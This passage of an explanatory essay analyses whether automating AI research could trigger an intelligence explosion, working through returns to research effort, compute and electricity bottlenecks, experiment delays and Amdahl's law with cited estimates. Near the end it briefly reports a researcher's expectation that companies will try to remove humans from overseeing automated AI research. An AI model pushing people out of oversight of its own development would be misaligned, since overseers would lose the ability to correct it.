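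The letter E also stood for a different quantity, the threshold elasticity that Cunningham and colleagues use to define self-sustaining acceleration. The two tests still agree, because in this model their elasticity equals 1 + λ − β, which is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β.

### Nine doublings

In their worked example, Chan and colleagues set λ to 1.40 and β to 1.01, so r is about 1.39. They start from an estimate that software improvements now double training efficiency every 4.5 months. Each doubling then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, so the next doubling takes about 76% as long. After nine doublings, the software is 512 times as efficient and is improving more than ten times as fast as at the start, so a year's progress at the original pace would take about five weeks.

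The same formula gives very different results for other values of λ and β:

| λ | β | r | First doubling | Ninth doubling | All nine doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 1.39 | 4.5 months | about 2 weeks | about 17 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 4.5 months | 4.5 months | 40.5 months |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 | 4.5 months | about 2 years | about 9 years |

In the row where r is 0.7, research counts as stalled even though software still becomes 512 times as good over nine years on unchanged hardware. Each doubling takes longer than the last, and only more chips could bring back the old pace.

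Progress could speed up before such a stall. The table starts from today's pace, but replacing thousands of human researchers with the equivalent of millions would probably raise the pace at once. Forethought considers a case where r is 0.7 and the first doubling after full automation takes one month. The next four take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software therefore improves about thirtyfold in a little under a year before the slowdown becomes severe. That is perhaps as much as leading systems were gaining each year from software, chips and spending combined when Forethought published.

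The ratio r determines whether progress speeds up or slows down, but the difference between λ and β determines how quickly. With r at 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the last in Forethought's example but only 23% longer in the table. The 17-month figure also depends on this difference, and its λ of 1.40 is hard to believe because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress more than two and a half times as fast. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, call estimates of λ above 1 unrealistic, although the λ and β behind the 17-month figure come from their own work. They say that the data are too limited to determine either exponent, and hope that the ratio is still about right. If both exponents were half as large, r would stay at 1.39, but a tenfold acceleration would take about 32 months instead of 17.

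The equation also cannot hold for long when r is above 1. If the 17-month example continued past the ninth doubling, software quality would become infinite at about 19 months. Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that such growth is harder to achieve than the economists' models suggest, because the time for each cycle of the loop would have to shrink rapidly towards zero. Chan and colleagues accept that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits.

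Nobody knows how far away those limits are. Forethought sees no reason to expect them just above human level. It argues that the first fully automated AI researchers will probably need far more computation in training than a human brain performs by adulthood, which suggests plenty of room for greater efficiency. However, some parts of the system have much less room to improve. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of low-level code that already achieves 50% of the efficiency its hardware allows, so its efficiency can at most double, however many AI systems work on it. If AI helps mainly with parts like this, research could speed up for a while and then slow down.

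### Estimates of r

Nobody has run AI research without people, so every estimate of r relies on historical data. Researchers compare how fast software improved with how fast the effort behind it grew.

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, studied a range of industries and found that ideas are getting harder to find. According to Chan and colleagues' summary of the evidence, fields such as computer hardware, agriculture and drug development have needed much more research labour to sustain the same rate of progress.

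This does not mean that r is low. Forethought cites an earlier estimate by Davidson that each doubling of cumulative research spending on computer hardware halved the cost of computing about seven times. For graphics chips, which run most AI, the figure was about five between 2006 and 2022. Both figures may be too high, and the spending includes equipment as well as labour, which makes r look higher than it would for labour alone. Still, they put r for hardware far above 1, even though the industry is known for needing ever more researchers. Cheaper chips do little to enlarge the workforce that designs the next ones, which is why chips have not improved explosively. According to Chan and colleagues, the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow a hundredfold, while an automated AI workforce could grow that much in months or years at the current pace of efficiency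 gains.

For software, Forethought collects Epoch AI's estimates from several fields. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition (range 0.8 to 2.4), 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and error), 1.1 for linear programming (a standard method of optimisation), 3.5 for programs that solve a common type of logic problem, and 0.8 for computer chess. Forethought gives most weight to image recognition because it is the closest of these to leading AI. But chess has by far the best record of progress, because engines have ratings that researchers can follow over time. For most of AI, researchers have only an average rate of improvement.

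Ho and Whitfill made new estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as a proxy for research effort. Their central estimates run from 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% interval for language models is 1.07 to 3.21, which only just excludes values below 1, where progress would fizzle out. The intervals for the other two fields are 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71. The second is wide enough to include both a loop that dies out quickly and one that accelerates sharply.

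Counting papers is a crude way to measure effort. For example, language models depend on residual connections, a technique that owes a lot to work on computer vision, so a count of language papers misses some of the effort behind these models. This distorts r if the missing effort grew faster or slower than the counted effort.

Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, which uses OpenAI's staff and computing power from 2022 to 2025. Compute spending grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold. They gave compute two thirds of the weight because it makes up roughly that share of research spending. Total research input therefore grew about 3.2-fold a year, while software efficiency grew about threefold. These figures give an r of about 0.96, slightly on the side of a stall. Ho and Whitfill suspect the true value is higher, because OpenAI also draws on academic research, where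 staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly.

### Why the past may mislead

All these estimates come from a period when AI companies were adding chips very quickly, so some of the progress credited to research may have come from the growth in computing power. Each new scale of hardware let researchers try easy ideas that nobody had been able to test before. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have to keep looking for improvements among ideas they could already test.

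Some algorithms also bring large gains only in very large training runs. The Transformer, for example, brings fairly small gains when there is little training compute. Cunningham and colleagues report an estimate that algorithmic progress in the first stage of training has been about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. To show how this could stall progress, they give an extreme case in which capability equals training compute (T) multiplied by either algorithm quality (A) or T, whichever is smaller. Better algorithms then help only until A reaches T, after which a company with no new chips makes no further progress, however good its AI researchers are.

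Cunningham and colleagues also offer the reply that companies may have found algorithms suited to huge training runs because they expected to have such runs. An AI system assigned to improve itself on fixed hardware might instead look for algorithms that get more out of small runs, as academic laboratories already do. This reply is reasonable, but nobody knows how many such algorithms exist.

Fixed hardware would also limit the number of experiments. Ho and Whitfill's simplest adjustment for this divides every estimate of r by three, which brings them all below 1.

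Correcting other omissions would raise r. Most estimates cover only the first and longest stage of training, leaving out later training and the tools that turn a model into an agent. Forethought thinks that including these gains could raise r by a factor of up to two, and that counting new capabilities, as well as ways to get existing ones with less compute, could plausibly double it again.

The model also treats researchers as interchangeable. Chan and colleagues point out that even a vast number of mediocre researchers may not be able to replace one genius. If so, making AI smarter would add more to research than using the same improvement to run more copies. But Ho and Whitfill note that if intelligence is counted as the output of research, that output has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, which would lower r.

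Forethought's best guess for r is 1 to 4 before allowing for fixed hardware and about 0.5 to 2 afterwards. The second range seems fair, and it leaves the question open. Chan and colleagues are more confident. Relying mainly on Ho and Whitfill's central estimates, they write that the evidence suggests diminishing returns would not prevent an intelligence explosion, though they stress that the data are limited. Ho and Whitfill drew a weaker conclusion from the same numbers, presenting them as a reason to run experiments.

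### How close is the loop to sustaining itself?

AI research is not yet fully automated, so a value of r does not show how strong the loop is today. Cunningham and colleagues estimate its current strength from three quantities, and the loop sustains itself if the product of the three is above 1.

The first is the return to research, or the growth of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. They take both to have roughly tripled each year, which makes the return 1. The second is how much capabilities improve as efficiency grows. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The third is how much each additional point raises research effort, and there is almost no direct evidence about it.

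They therefore work out how large it would need to be. For the loop to keep up its own pace, the 7 points from one tripling of efficiency must roughly triple research effort, so that the next tripling comes just as quickly. Each point must then raise effort by about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

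To estimate how close companies are to the threshold, Cunningham and colleagues compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from February 2025, which scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave no clear uplift at the start of this period. For the end, they use Anthropic's March 2026 survey, in which staff reported producing four times as much with AI. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so they judge that the loop is below the threshold for now, though they do not rule out that it will become self-sustaining in the near future.

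There are good reasons to think 9% is too high. The survey figure is very likely an overestimate, as the survey paper acknowledges, and it covers only labour. If labour and chips matter equally, as in Cotra's estimate, a fourfold rise in labour only doubles research effort, which lowers the 9% to a little over 4% per point.

But 9% is an average over a period in which AI went from barely useful to very useful. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points and none from the first eight, the recent rate would be about 19% per point, which is above the threshold. Something like this is plausible because AI's share of research work has risen steadily, but nobody has measured it.

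The threshold is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year when all stages of training are included. That figure would lower the threshold to about 7%, and even the average rate would pass it. But research effort may also have grown faster than they assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to AI coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort grew faster than assumed while efficiency grew at the same rate, the return to research would be lower and the threshold higher.

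Research effort would have had to rise roughly tenfold to meet the condition across all 16 points. Anthropic's October polls put the average speed-up at about 12 times, but they were about a more capable model and have the same weaknesses as the March survey. The loop was probably below the threshold when Cunningham and colleagues made their calculation, but by less than the uncertainty in the numbers.

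### Naam's case for diminishing returns

Ramez Naam, a futurist and science fiction author, thinks the loop is much further from sustaining itself. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he argues that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to do so. He expects AI to keep improving far faster than almost any other technology, but sees no evidence of a sudden explosion.

His chart of the loop's strength uses the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose own rough figures imply a shortfall of less than a factor of two. In their model, a shortfall of 5 to 10 times would mean that research effort rose only about 1.3 to 1.6 times over those 16 points. This is possible, since technical workers in a METR survey that Cunningham and colleagues cite reported that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, and such reports tend to be too high. But researchers at a leading AI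 company probably gain more, because they have the best models and know how to use them.

Naam also argues from the trends that impressive AI numbers come with sharply diminishing returns, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to maintain it. Google's experience fits the last point, since AI wrote most of its production code while the company's capability index rose no faster than before.

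Arguments from curves like these depend on the choice of scale. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, each extra point takes about 17% more training compute than the one before, so returns appear to diminish sharply. But the size of a point is a convention. Cunningham and colleagues use the exponential of the index instead, and on that scale 1% more compute brings about 6.5% more capability, so the same data show steeply increasing returns. Whether the loop sustains itself depends on how much more research a better model gets done, which neither graph measures. Their estimate of the loop's strength is the same on either scale, so it is a better argument for Naam's view than the shape of any curve.

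Naam's claim that there were no signs of runaway acceleration has become harder to assess. He published it on 27 September 2026, about six weeks before METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at around twice the earlier rate. A single doubling is compatible with a feedback loop well below the threshold for runaway acceleration, but it does mean that progress sped up rather than continuing at a steady rate. Naam notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress and that he could be the next to do so.

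### More agents and better agents

In the growth model, λ represents what a larger workforce adds, and several sceptics think it is low for AI agents. In a later essay, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) doubts that large numbers of agents working in parallel will bring dramatic gains. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, similarly expects in *Lossy self-improvement* that the more agents and compute companies put on a problem, "the more loss and repetition shows up". If λ were 0.5, a hundred times as many agents would make progress only ten times as fast, and the loop would accelerate only if β were below 0.5.

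An experiment by METR in July 2026, described by Cunningham and colleagues, supports the sceptics. METR had AI agents speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. People who had contributed to the contest estimated that each 1% improvement cost about $2,500 in human labour. The agents found their first improvements much more cheaply, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that the agents quickly found the easy improvements and then very little more.

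The result comes from a single run and shows what happens when a company spends more on the same model. A better model might find improvements that are harder to find. For the loop's gains to compound, each new AI researcher has to be better than the last at finding further improvements.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) tested this directly by comparing a research agent called AIDE with a version produced by an earlier round of self-improvement. Each agent ran a new round of self-improvement, with three attempts of 50 steps. The two reached similar levels on average, with the original slightly ahead. Three attempts each are too few to show which is better, but the improved agent was not obviously worse.

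## Could a shortage of computing power or time for experiments stop the loop?

Nobody can reliably tell from the description of a new training method whether it will work. Someone has to train a model with it, and that takes chips and time. A million AI researchers might propose a million changes in a day, but a company with a fixed stock of chips could test only a small fraction of them. The AI researchers also run on chips, which leaves fewer for experiments.

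Most estimates of r, the returns to research effort, either leave out limits on computing power and time for experiments or correct for them only roughly. How serious these limits are depends on how far extra thinking can replace extra experiments.

### How far can labour replace chips?

Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a constant-elasticity production function, which Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) applies to AI research. Let K be the computing power for experiments, L the research labour, and F the pace of software progress they produce together. If the two inputs have equal weights,

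F = (½ × K^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

When K and L are both 1, F is also 1. Suppose automation raises L to 100 while K stays at 1. If σ is 2, then ρ is 0.5 and F is (½ + ½ × 10)², so research goes about 30 times as fast with no new chips. If σ is 0.5, then ρ is −1 and F is 1/(½ + ½ × 1/100), or about 1.98. More labour can never raise F to 2, because F is now the harmonic mean of K and L, which is always less than twice the smaller one.

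The same calculation for other elasticities gives these speeds:

| σ | 100 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | just under 2 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 20 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 316 | none |
| 2 | 30 | about 25,000 | none |

A company that reached its ceiling would soon slow down, because new ideas would keep getting harder to find and the company could no longer raise its research output to compensate.

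In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) apply this to a company that has fully automated its research and adds no chips. If σ is above 1, the loop accelerates whenever r is above 1, as in the simpler growth model. If σ is exactly 1, labour's weight reduces r, as in Ho and Whitfill's correction, which gave labour a weight of one third. If σ is below 1, the loop can keep accelerating only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. But in that case a fixed team of human researchers could also have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

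### What AI companies' spending suggests

Most estimates of σ come from other industries. Forethought cites an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing, which would limit AI software progress to about six times its present pace, and reports that estimates from across the economy imply limits of roughly 2 to 100 times the present pace. The studies behind these estimates often cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital changed only about twofold, whereas in an automated laboratory it might change a thousandfold or more.

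Whitfill and Wu therefore collected 27 company-years of data on AI companies themselves, covering DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and the Chinese company DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of people and compute for their research. When wages rise relative to the price of compute, a company should shift towards compute, and the size of the shift shows how well compute and people can replace each other. If compute per employee rises by 2% for each 1% rise in relative wages, σ is 2.

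The baseline version uses the total amount of research compute. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and companies used far more of it per employee. This gives an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 2.58, which means labour and compute replace each other easily, so the loop could run on fixed hardware.

The other version is based on how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest training runs. Those runs grew so fast that each experiment near that size became more expensive, even though chips became cheaper. The cost of an experiment rose faster than wages, yet companies did not shift their spending towards people. This version's estimate of σ is −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

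Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company spent a third as much on it as on training, a ratio the press had reported for OpenAI in 2024. This assumption weakens the frontier version most, because it keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data. The data therefore contain no evidence of how companies respond when that number changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the frontier estimate could be badly wrong for this reason. The baseline estimate depends on how they calculated the price of compute. A different method lowered σ from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold of 1 but too close to distinguish from it.

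The study is more useful for pointing out that the answer depends on whether worthwhile experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Chan and colleagues agree. They conclude from the limited data that software alone could not produce an intelligence explosion if experiments need proportionally more compute as training runs grow, and that nobody yet knows whether they need it.

METR's assessment of Anthropic is weak evidence against a σ of zero, unless compute for experiments also grew faster. It found that the company's research had roughly doubled in speed, probably mainly because of AI. If σ were zero, AI labour could not have sped up research without more experiments. The finding is consistent with a σ of 0.5, which would allow about a doubling.

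### Smaller, cheaper and better-chosen experiments

Researchers test most ideas on small models first. If results from runs a thousandth of the size carry over reliably to large ones, a company can run a thousand experiments with the compute of one large run. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a fixed advantage of this kind makes research faster but does not change whether the loop sustains itself. To change that, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at extrapolating, so that ever smaller experiments gave the same information.

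Small experiments can mislead even very good researchers. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published formulas that predict how a language model improves with size, data and compute, and advised developers to increase data more slowly than model size. But within two years, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues corrected this advice, finding that the two should grow equally. Later studies traced the error partly to the small size of the earlier experiments. By one estimate, following the older advice would have wasted nearly three quarters of the compute in a large 2023 training run.

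Better software can also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Both inputs to the production function then double, so research output doubles whatever the value of σ, and the condition for acceleration is again that r is above 1. The objection assumed that one essential input stays fixed, and Forethought argues that this assumption no longer holds.

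The argument works only if experiments on models of a given capability remain useful. If researchers need to test ideas on something close to their best model, and they use every efficiency gain to make that model better, the number of tests they can run stays the same. Forethought replies that such a limit should already have slowed progress. Over the past decade, the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the world could run fewer near-frontier experiments, yet algorithms did not improve more slowly. This is good evidence against a rigid limit. But the number of researchers also grew over that decade, and larger training runs may have produced some of the improvement.

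Researchers can use less compute by stopping failing experiments early, optimising existing code, or improving the tools around a finished model without retraining it. If AI systems become better at choosing experiments, the same experimental compute also produces more progress. *TasteVal* (2026), which compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, adds this effect to the model by Cunningham and colleagues. In the original model, more capable AI helped only by getting more work out of the chips that run it.

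In an ordinary production function, the scarcest input limits total output. Forethought suggests that AI research may be more like a set of alternative routes, only one of which has to work. It doubts that progress would be capped at less than ten times the present pace, and puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, most likely between 0.83 and 1. Within that range, a shortage of chips would hardly matter at first but could matter a great deal after labour had grown 100,000-fold. These figures are reasonable but untested guesses, based on conversations with AI researchers and reasoning about what abundant labour could do.

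Ho and Whitfill propose ways to test this. A company or funder could give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how many improvements each group finds. Others could check whether methods that work in small training runs still work in large ones. Only a few companies can afford to do the second test at the frontier, because it requires a frontier training run.

### Gains that appear only at scale

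Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, calls the step from small models to large ones a crux in the debate. The most detailed evidence on it comes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025). By an earlier estimate, better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

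They began by removing improvements one at a time from a small modern Transformer, such as the method for adjusting the model's numbers during training or for keeping signals within a stable range. Most of these improvements had less than doubled efficiency. Multiplying the separate gains together, including the gain from the switch to the Transformer itself, suggested a total of about 22 times, but the actual combined gain was about 8 times. Even when they allowed generously for inventions they could not test, the total for small models was under 100 times.

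They then trained Transformers and LSTMs, the older design that Transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and about 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The Transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run, and extending the trend to the scale of 2023 gives an advantage of about 350 times for an early Transformer. The corrected balance of model size and data multiplies this by 3.7, and all the other improvements together multiply it by 2.6, for a total of about 3,400 times. The Transformer and the corrected balance account for 88% of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale, and the gain from both depends on the size of the run.

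These findings suggest three reasons a loop on fixed hardware would be weaker. First, some measured software progress needs no new ideas. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of Transformers of the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. Their efficiency appears to rise by about 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with an ordinary Transformer. This is because the Transformer's original advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training runs. A company that stopped adding chips would immediately stop making this kind of progress, although estimates of r may credit it to researchers.

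Fixed hardware would also make important new algorithms harder to recognize. An algorithm that brings large gains at scale may look unremarkable in a small test, or could even make small models worse. A million AI researchers limited to small experiments might therefore discard an algorithm as important as the Transformer.

The last problem is that small models have benefited much less from better algorithms. At the smallest scale Gundlach and colleagues considered, algorithms may have improved efficiency only about 20-fold in a decade, compared with about 32-fold from better hardware. This suggests the loop would run much more slowly at a company that had to rely on gains available in small runs.

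The numbers are less certain than the general pattern. The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model), so the figures for 2023 come from extending the trend to training runs many thousands of times larger, and a small error in the slope would change them a lot. Better-tuned LSTMs might also have narrowed the gap. The study covers only the first stage of training and inventions up to 2023, so it leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. By one estimate, reasoning models brought a gain equivalent to using ten times as much compute in the first stage of training.

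Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* finds that scale-dependent inventions make an explosion less likely. It also finds that some earlier analyses underestimated how fast software improves, which makes an explosion more likely, and it leaves the net effect open. The companies with the best automated researchers also have the most chips, so even their small experiments are fairly large. The limit would affect them gradually, as they ran out of easy gains at their present scale.

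### Experiments that have to wait for each other

Research would take time even with unlimited chips. Suppose an experiment takes a week and a new method needs ten rounds of testing, each based on the results of the last. The work takes ten weeks however many chips are available. The steps within a training run must also happen in order, because each step starts from the model's numbers after the previous one. Extra chips can let a company run more experiments at the same time, but only faster chips or better methods shorten each one.

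The economist Phil Trammell argues that growth models have neglected the time taken by steps that must happen one after another. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), he points out that the standard models allow progress to become arbitrarily fast if a company adds enough researchers at once. His counterexample is a robot factory. The factory will not double its productivity in ten minutes, however many engineers join the team, because someone has to find an improvement, install it, test it and then start on the next one.

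Only so many researchers, then, can do useful work at once. Better tools raise that number. A good simulator would let the factory's engineers test many changes at once, and software that coordinates teams of AI agents does something similar for AI research. Trammell calls such tools parallelisation technology, and the outcome depends on how fast they improve relative to growth in the number of researchers. If the tools keep up, the usual models hold. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows, but faster than the technology being researched improves, an explosion still happens but takes longer. If they improve more slowly than that technology, automation may raise the growth rate once without making it rise indefinitely.

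AIs doing research should be easier to coordinate than people. A new copy needs no training period and can read every experiment log. Trammell expects a large one-time jump from this. But copies of one model tend to share blind spots, so the thousandth copy may add little that the first did not think of. He expects better training to eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones. He claims only that historical estimates of r cannot rule out the possibility that these limits will prevent an explosion. Nobody has measured how fast parallelisation technology improves, so he suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period and recording when additional agents stop helping.

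Full training runs cause the longest delays, as they can last three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention that companies can get around this by repeatedly training an existing model further instead of starting again, or by using efficiency gains to shorten the run. But on fixed hardware, a one-month run has a third of the compute of a three-month run, so software has to become three times as efficient just to produce an equally good model. At the recent rate of improvement, that uses up about a year of progress.

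In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord works out what happens if each trip round the loop must take some minimum time. In one of his examples, which comes from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff, machines do the research that doubles their own speed. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next six months, and so on, which leads to infinite speed after four years. If no doubling can take less than three months, the machines complete four doublings in three years and nine months and then continue at four doublings a year. The doublings stop coming faster, but the machines' speed still grows sixteenfold every year.

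A minimum time per round limits how fast the loop can go but does not stop it. If each round brought larger proportional gains than the last, growth could keep accelerating. Ord thinks a likely course is a period of acceleration while the rounds get shorter, then steady growth at a much higher rate than people could achieve alone, and finally a levelling off as improvements run out. He doubts that very short loops change this. An agent can redesign its own tools in seconds, but it will probably soon run out of useful changes unless the model itself improves.

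Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar result with a different model. He calculates how much an improvement in AI's research ability multiplies from one development cycle to the next, after allowing for the increasing difficulty of research. If this multiplier is above 1, improvements compound, and the length of the cycle affects only how fast they compound. With a multiplier of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, an early improvement could grow at most 2.25-fold in a year, however much research the company did. A loop this slow could be self-sustaining for some time before anyone could tell it from ordinary fast progress.

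Delays alone are therefore unlikely to cause a stall, but they make a rapid takeoff less abrupt and give other limits more time to take effect.

### Chips, electricity and money

The discussion so far has assumed a fixed stock of chips, but companies keep adding to it. New chips let them run more experiments and train larger models, so they can achieve the gains that depend on scale. But steady growth in hardware does not make the loop self-sustaining. The LessWrong post *More compute -> people run more experiments -> higher chance to discover better algorithms* explains that multiplying one exponential by another only gives a faster exponential. The growth rate of hardware would itself have to rise to turn steady progress into acceleration.

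The wider economy might make that possible. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which advances in one field help research in others and higher output pays for more research. In a simulation based on recent AI trends, fully automating software research and automating only 5% of other sectors produces infinite growth within six years. But turning money into working chips takes years, and Ord estimates that designing a successor to the printing process behind today's most advanced chips takes decades.

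Electricity is a nearer limit. Data centres used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, Enlit World reported in *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds* (April 2026). In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that this would double to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies, with AI facilities causing about three quarters of the increase. Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (November 2026) that the agency expects slow grid connections to hold back growth, along with shortages of memory, power equipment and chip packaging, the step that joins processors and memory into one unit. Planned projects in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland need far more power than the local grids can supply, and companies will not build all of them.

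A doubling in five years is growth of about 16% a year. The training compute of notable AI models has grown about fourfold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. More efficient chips can cover part of the difference, and AI can take a larger share of the world's data centres, but neither can sustain fourfold annual growth for long. Unless power supplies expand much faster than the agency projects, growth in training compute will probably have to slow. Software would then need to improve faster to keep AI progress at its present pace.

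AI companies also have to pay for all of this. Chan and colleagues report that the leading ones are spending more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined. If OpenAI's spending on compute grew for four more years at its 2022 to 2025 rate, it would be nearly 190 times as large. Investors can cover the cost for a while, but only if they expect enough revenue later.

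Revenue depends on what AI can do for customers. If the loop improved little besides AI's ability to do AI research, as Cunningham and colleagues think possible, companies might not earn much more. The money for new chips could then run out while the research was still speeding up.

A fall in investment would then stop training runs from growing, end the gains that depend on scale, and leave experiments competing with customers for the same chips. A company short of money would probably cut the experiments first, because customers pay for their use of the chips straight away, while experiments bring in money later, if at all.

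## Could human judgement and hard-to-check work hold the loop back?

A company with unlimited chips would still have to decide which experiments to run and which results to believe. AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still choose the goals and make many of the judgements. If AI cannot take over that work, the loop can go only as fast as people can do it.

### Amdahl's law in numbers

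Amdahl's law has a simple formula. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a project takes 100 hours, half of them coding, and AI makes coding 8 times faster. The project now takes 50 hours of other work and about 6 hours of coding, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, research could go only twice as fast. If AI sped up everything except a fifth of the work, the ceiling would be 5 times.

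The formula assumes that every project needs the same mix of coding and other work. But researchers can change the mix when code becomes easy to produce, for example by programming fifty variants of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to try. Here the elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well code can replace the rest of a researcher's work.

Thomas Kwa of METR used this idea to interpret Anthropic's report that its engineers merge 8 times as much code per day as they used to. His model assumes that researchers once spent half their time coding, that they divide their time in the most productive way, and that AI helps with nothing except code. If AI makes an hour of coding s times as productive, the researcher's uplift is

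U = (½ × s^(σ−1) + ½)^(1/(σ−1))

When σ is 0, this is Amdahl's law again. The model gives these results:

| σ | Uplift if coding is 8 times faster per hour | Uplift if researchers produce 8 times as much code | Hourly speed-up needed for 8 times the code | Time still spent coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.8 | impossible | none is enough | – |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 23 times | 17% |
| 1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 8 times | 50% |
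| 2 | 4.5 | 2.9 | 4.8 times | 83% |

The assumption about substitution matters a great deal if we know only how much faster coding has become, but it hardly matters once we know how much code researchers produce. When code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers respond to faster coding by shifting time to that other work. They would then write 8 times as much code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would also free a lot of time for everything else. If every project needed a fixed mix of code and other work, code output could never more than double, because the other work would hold it back. Anthropic's eightfold rise is therefore evidence against the strictest form of Amdahl's law, as long as the new code is about as useful as the old.

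Counting lines of code may overstate how much more work people do with AI. In METR's trial from early 2025, programmers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. Kwa also points out that people write code of little value when it takes almost no effort. His central estimate of the uplift, about 2.5, allows for these problems, but some of his colleagues disagree with it. One of them, Nate Rush, suggested that the real increase in code might be nearer 2.5 times than 8, which would lower the uplift to about 1.6. A software developer who commented on the analysis said that easier coding let their team test more product ideas, but the team found good ones only about as often as before.

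Making researchers faster may not speed up AI progress by as much, since experiments also need chips. Redwood Research guesses that making research labour 5 times as fast would double the overall pace. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace would take an uplift of about 40 times, roughly ten times what it was seeing.

### Code review and other queues

When one step gets faster, work piles up at the next. At Anthropic, it piled up at code review, where an engineer reads a colleague's change before it goes into the main codebase. Suppose a change takes eight hours to write and one hour to review. If Claude writes it in minutes, review becomes nearly all of the remaining work, and the company can produce at most nine times as many changes with the same human hours.

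Anthropic has responded by having Claude review every proposed code change for bugs and security flaws. The company ran this reviewer on its past code and found that it would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on the Claude website. Some of the best engineers in the field had missed those bugs, so the reviewer clearly adds something. But it would have missed the other two thirds, so the result gives little reason to take people out of the process.

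Staff also now come up with far more ideas for projects, tools and simulations than the company can pursue, so more of the effort goes into choosing among them.

Companies have a strong incentive to clear such queues. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Most expected AI to become a better programmer first and to take on more independent research later. In the early stage, human oversight would still limit the pace. One professor expected that people would eventually become the bottleneck and that "the companies will try to remove the humans, by all means". The academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies.

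Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop Anthropic's research from accelerating further over the next year. However, much of METR's evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and bottlenecks in judgement are more likely to show up in tasks without them.

### Cheaper AI workers and more capable ones

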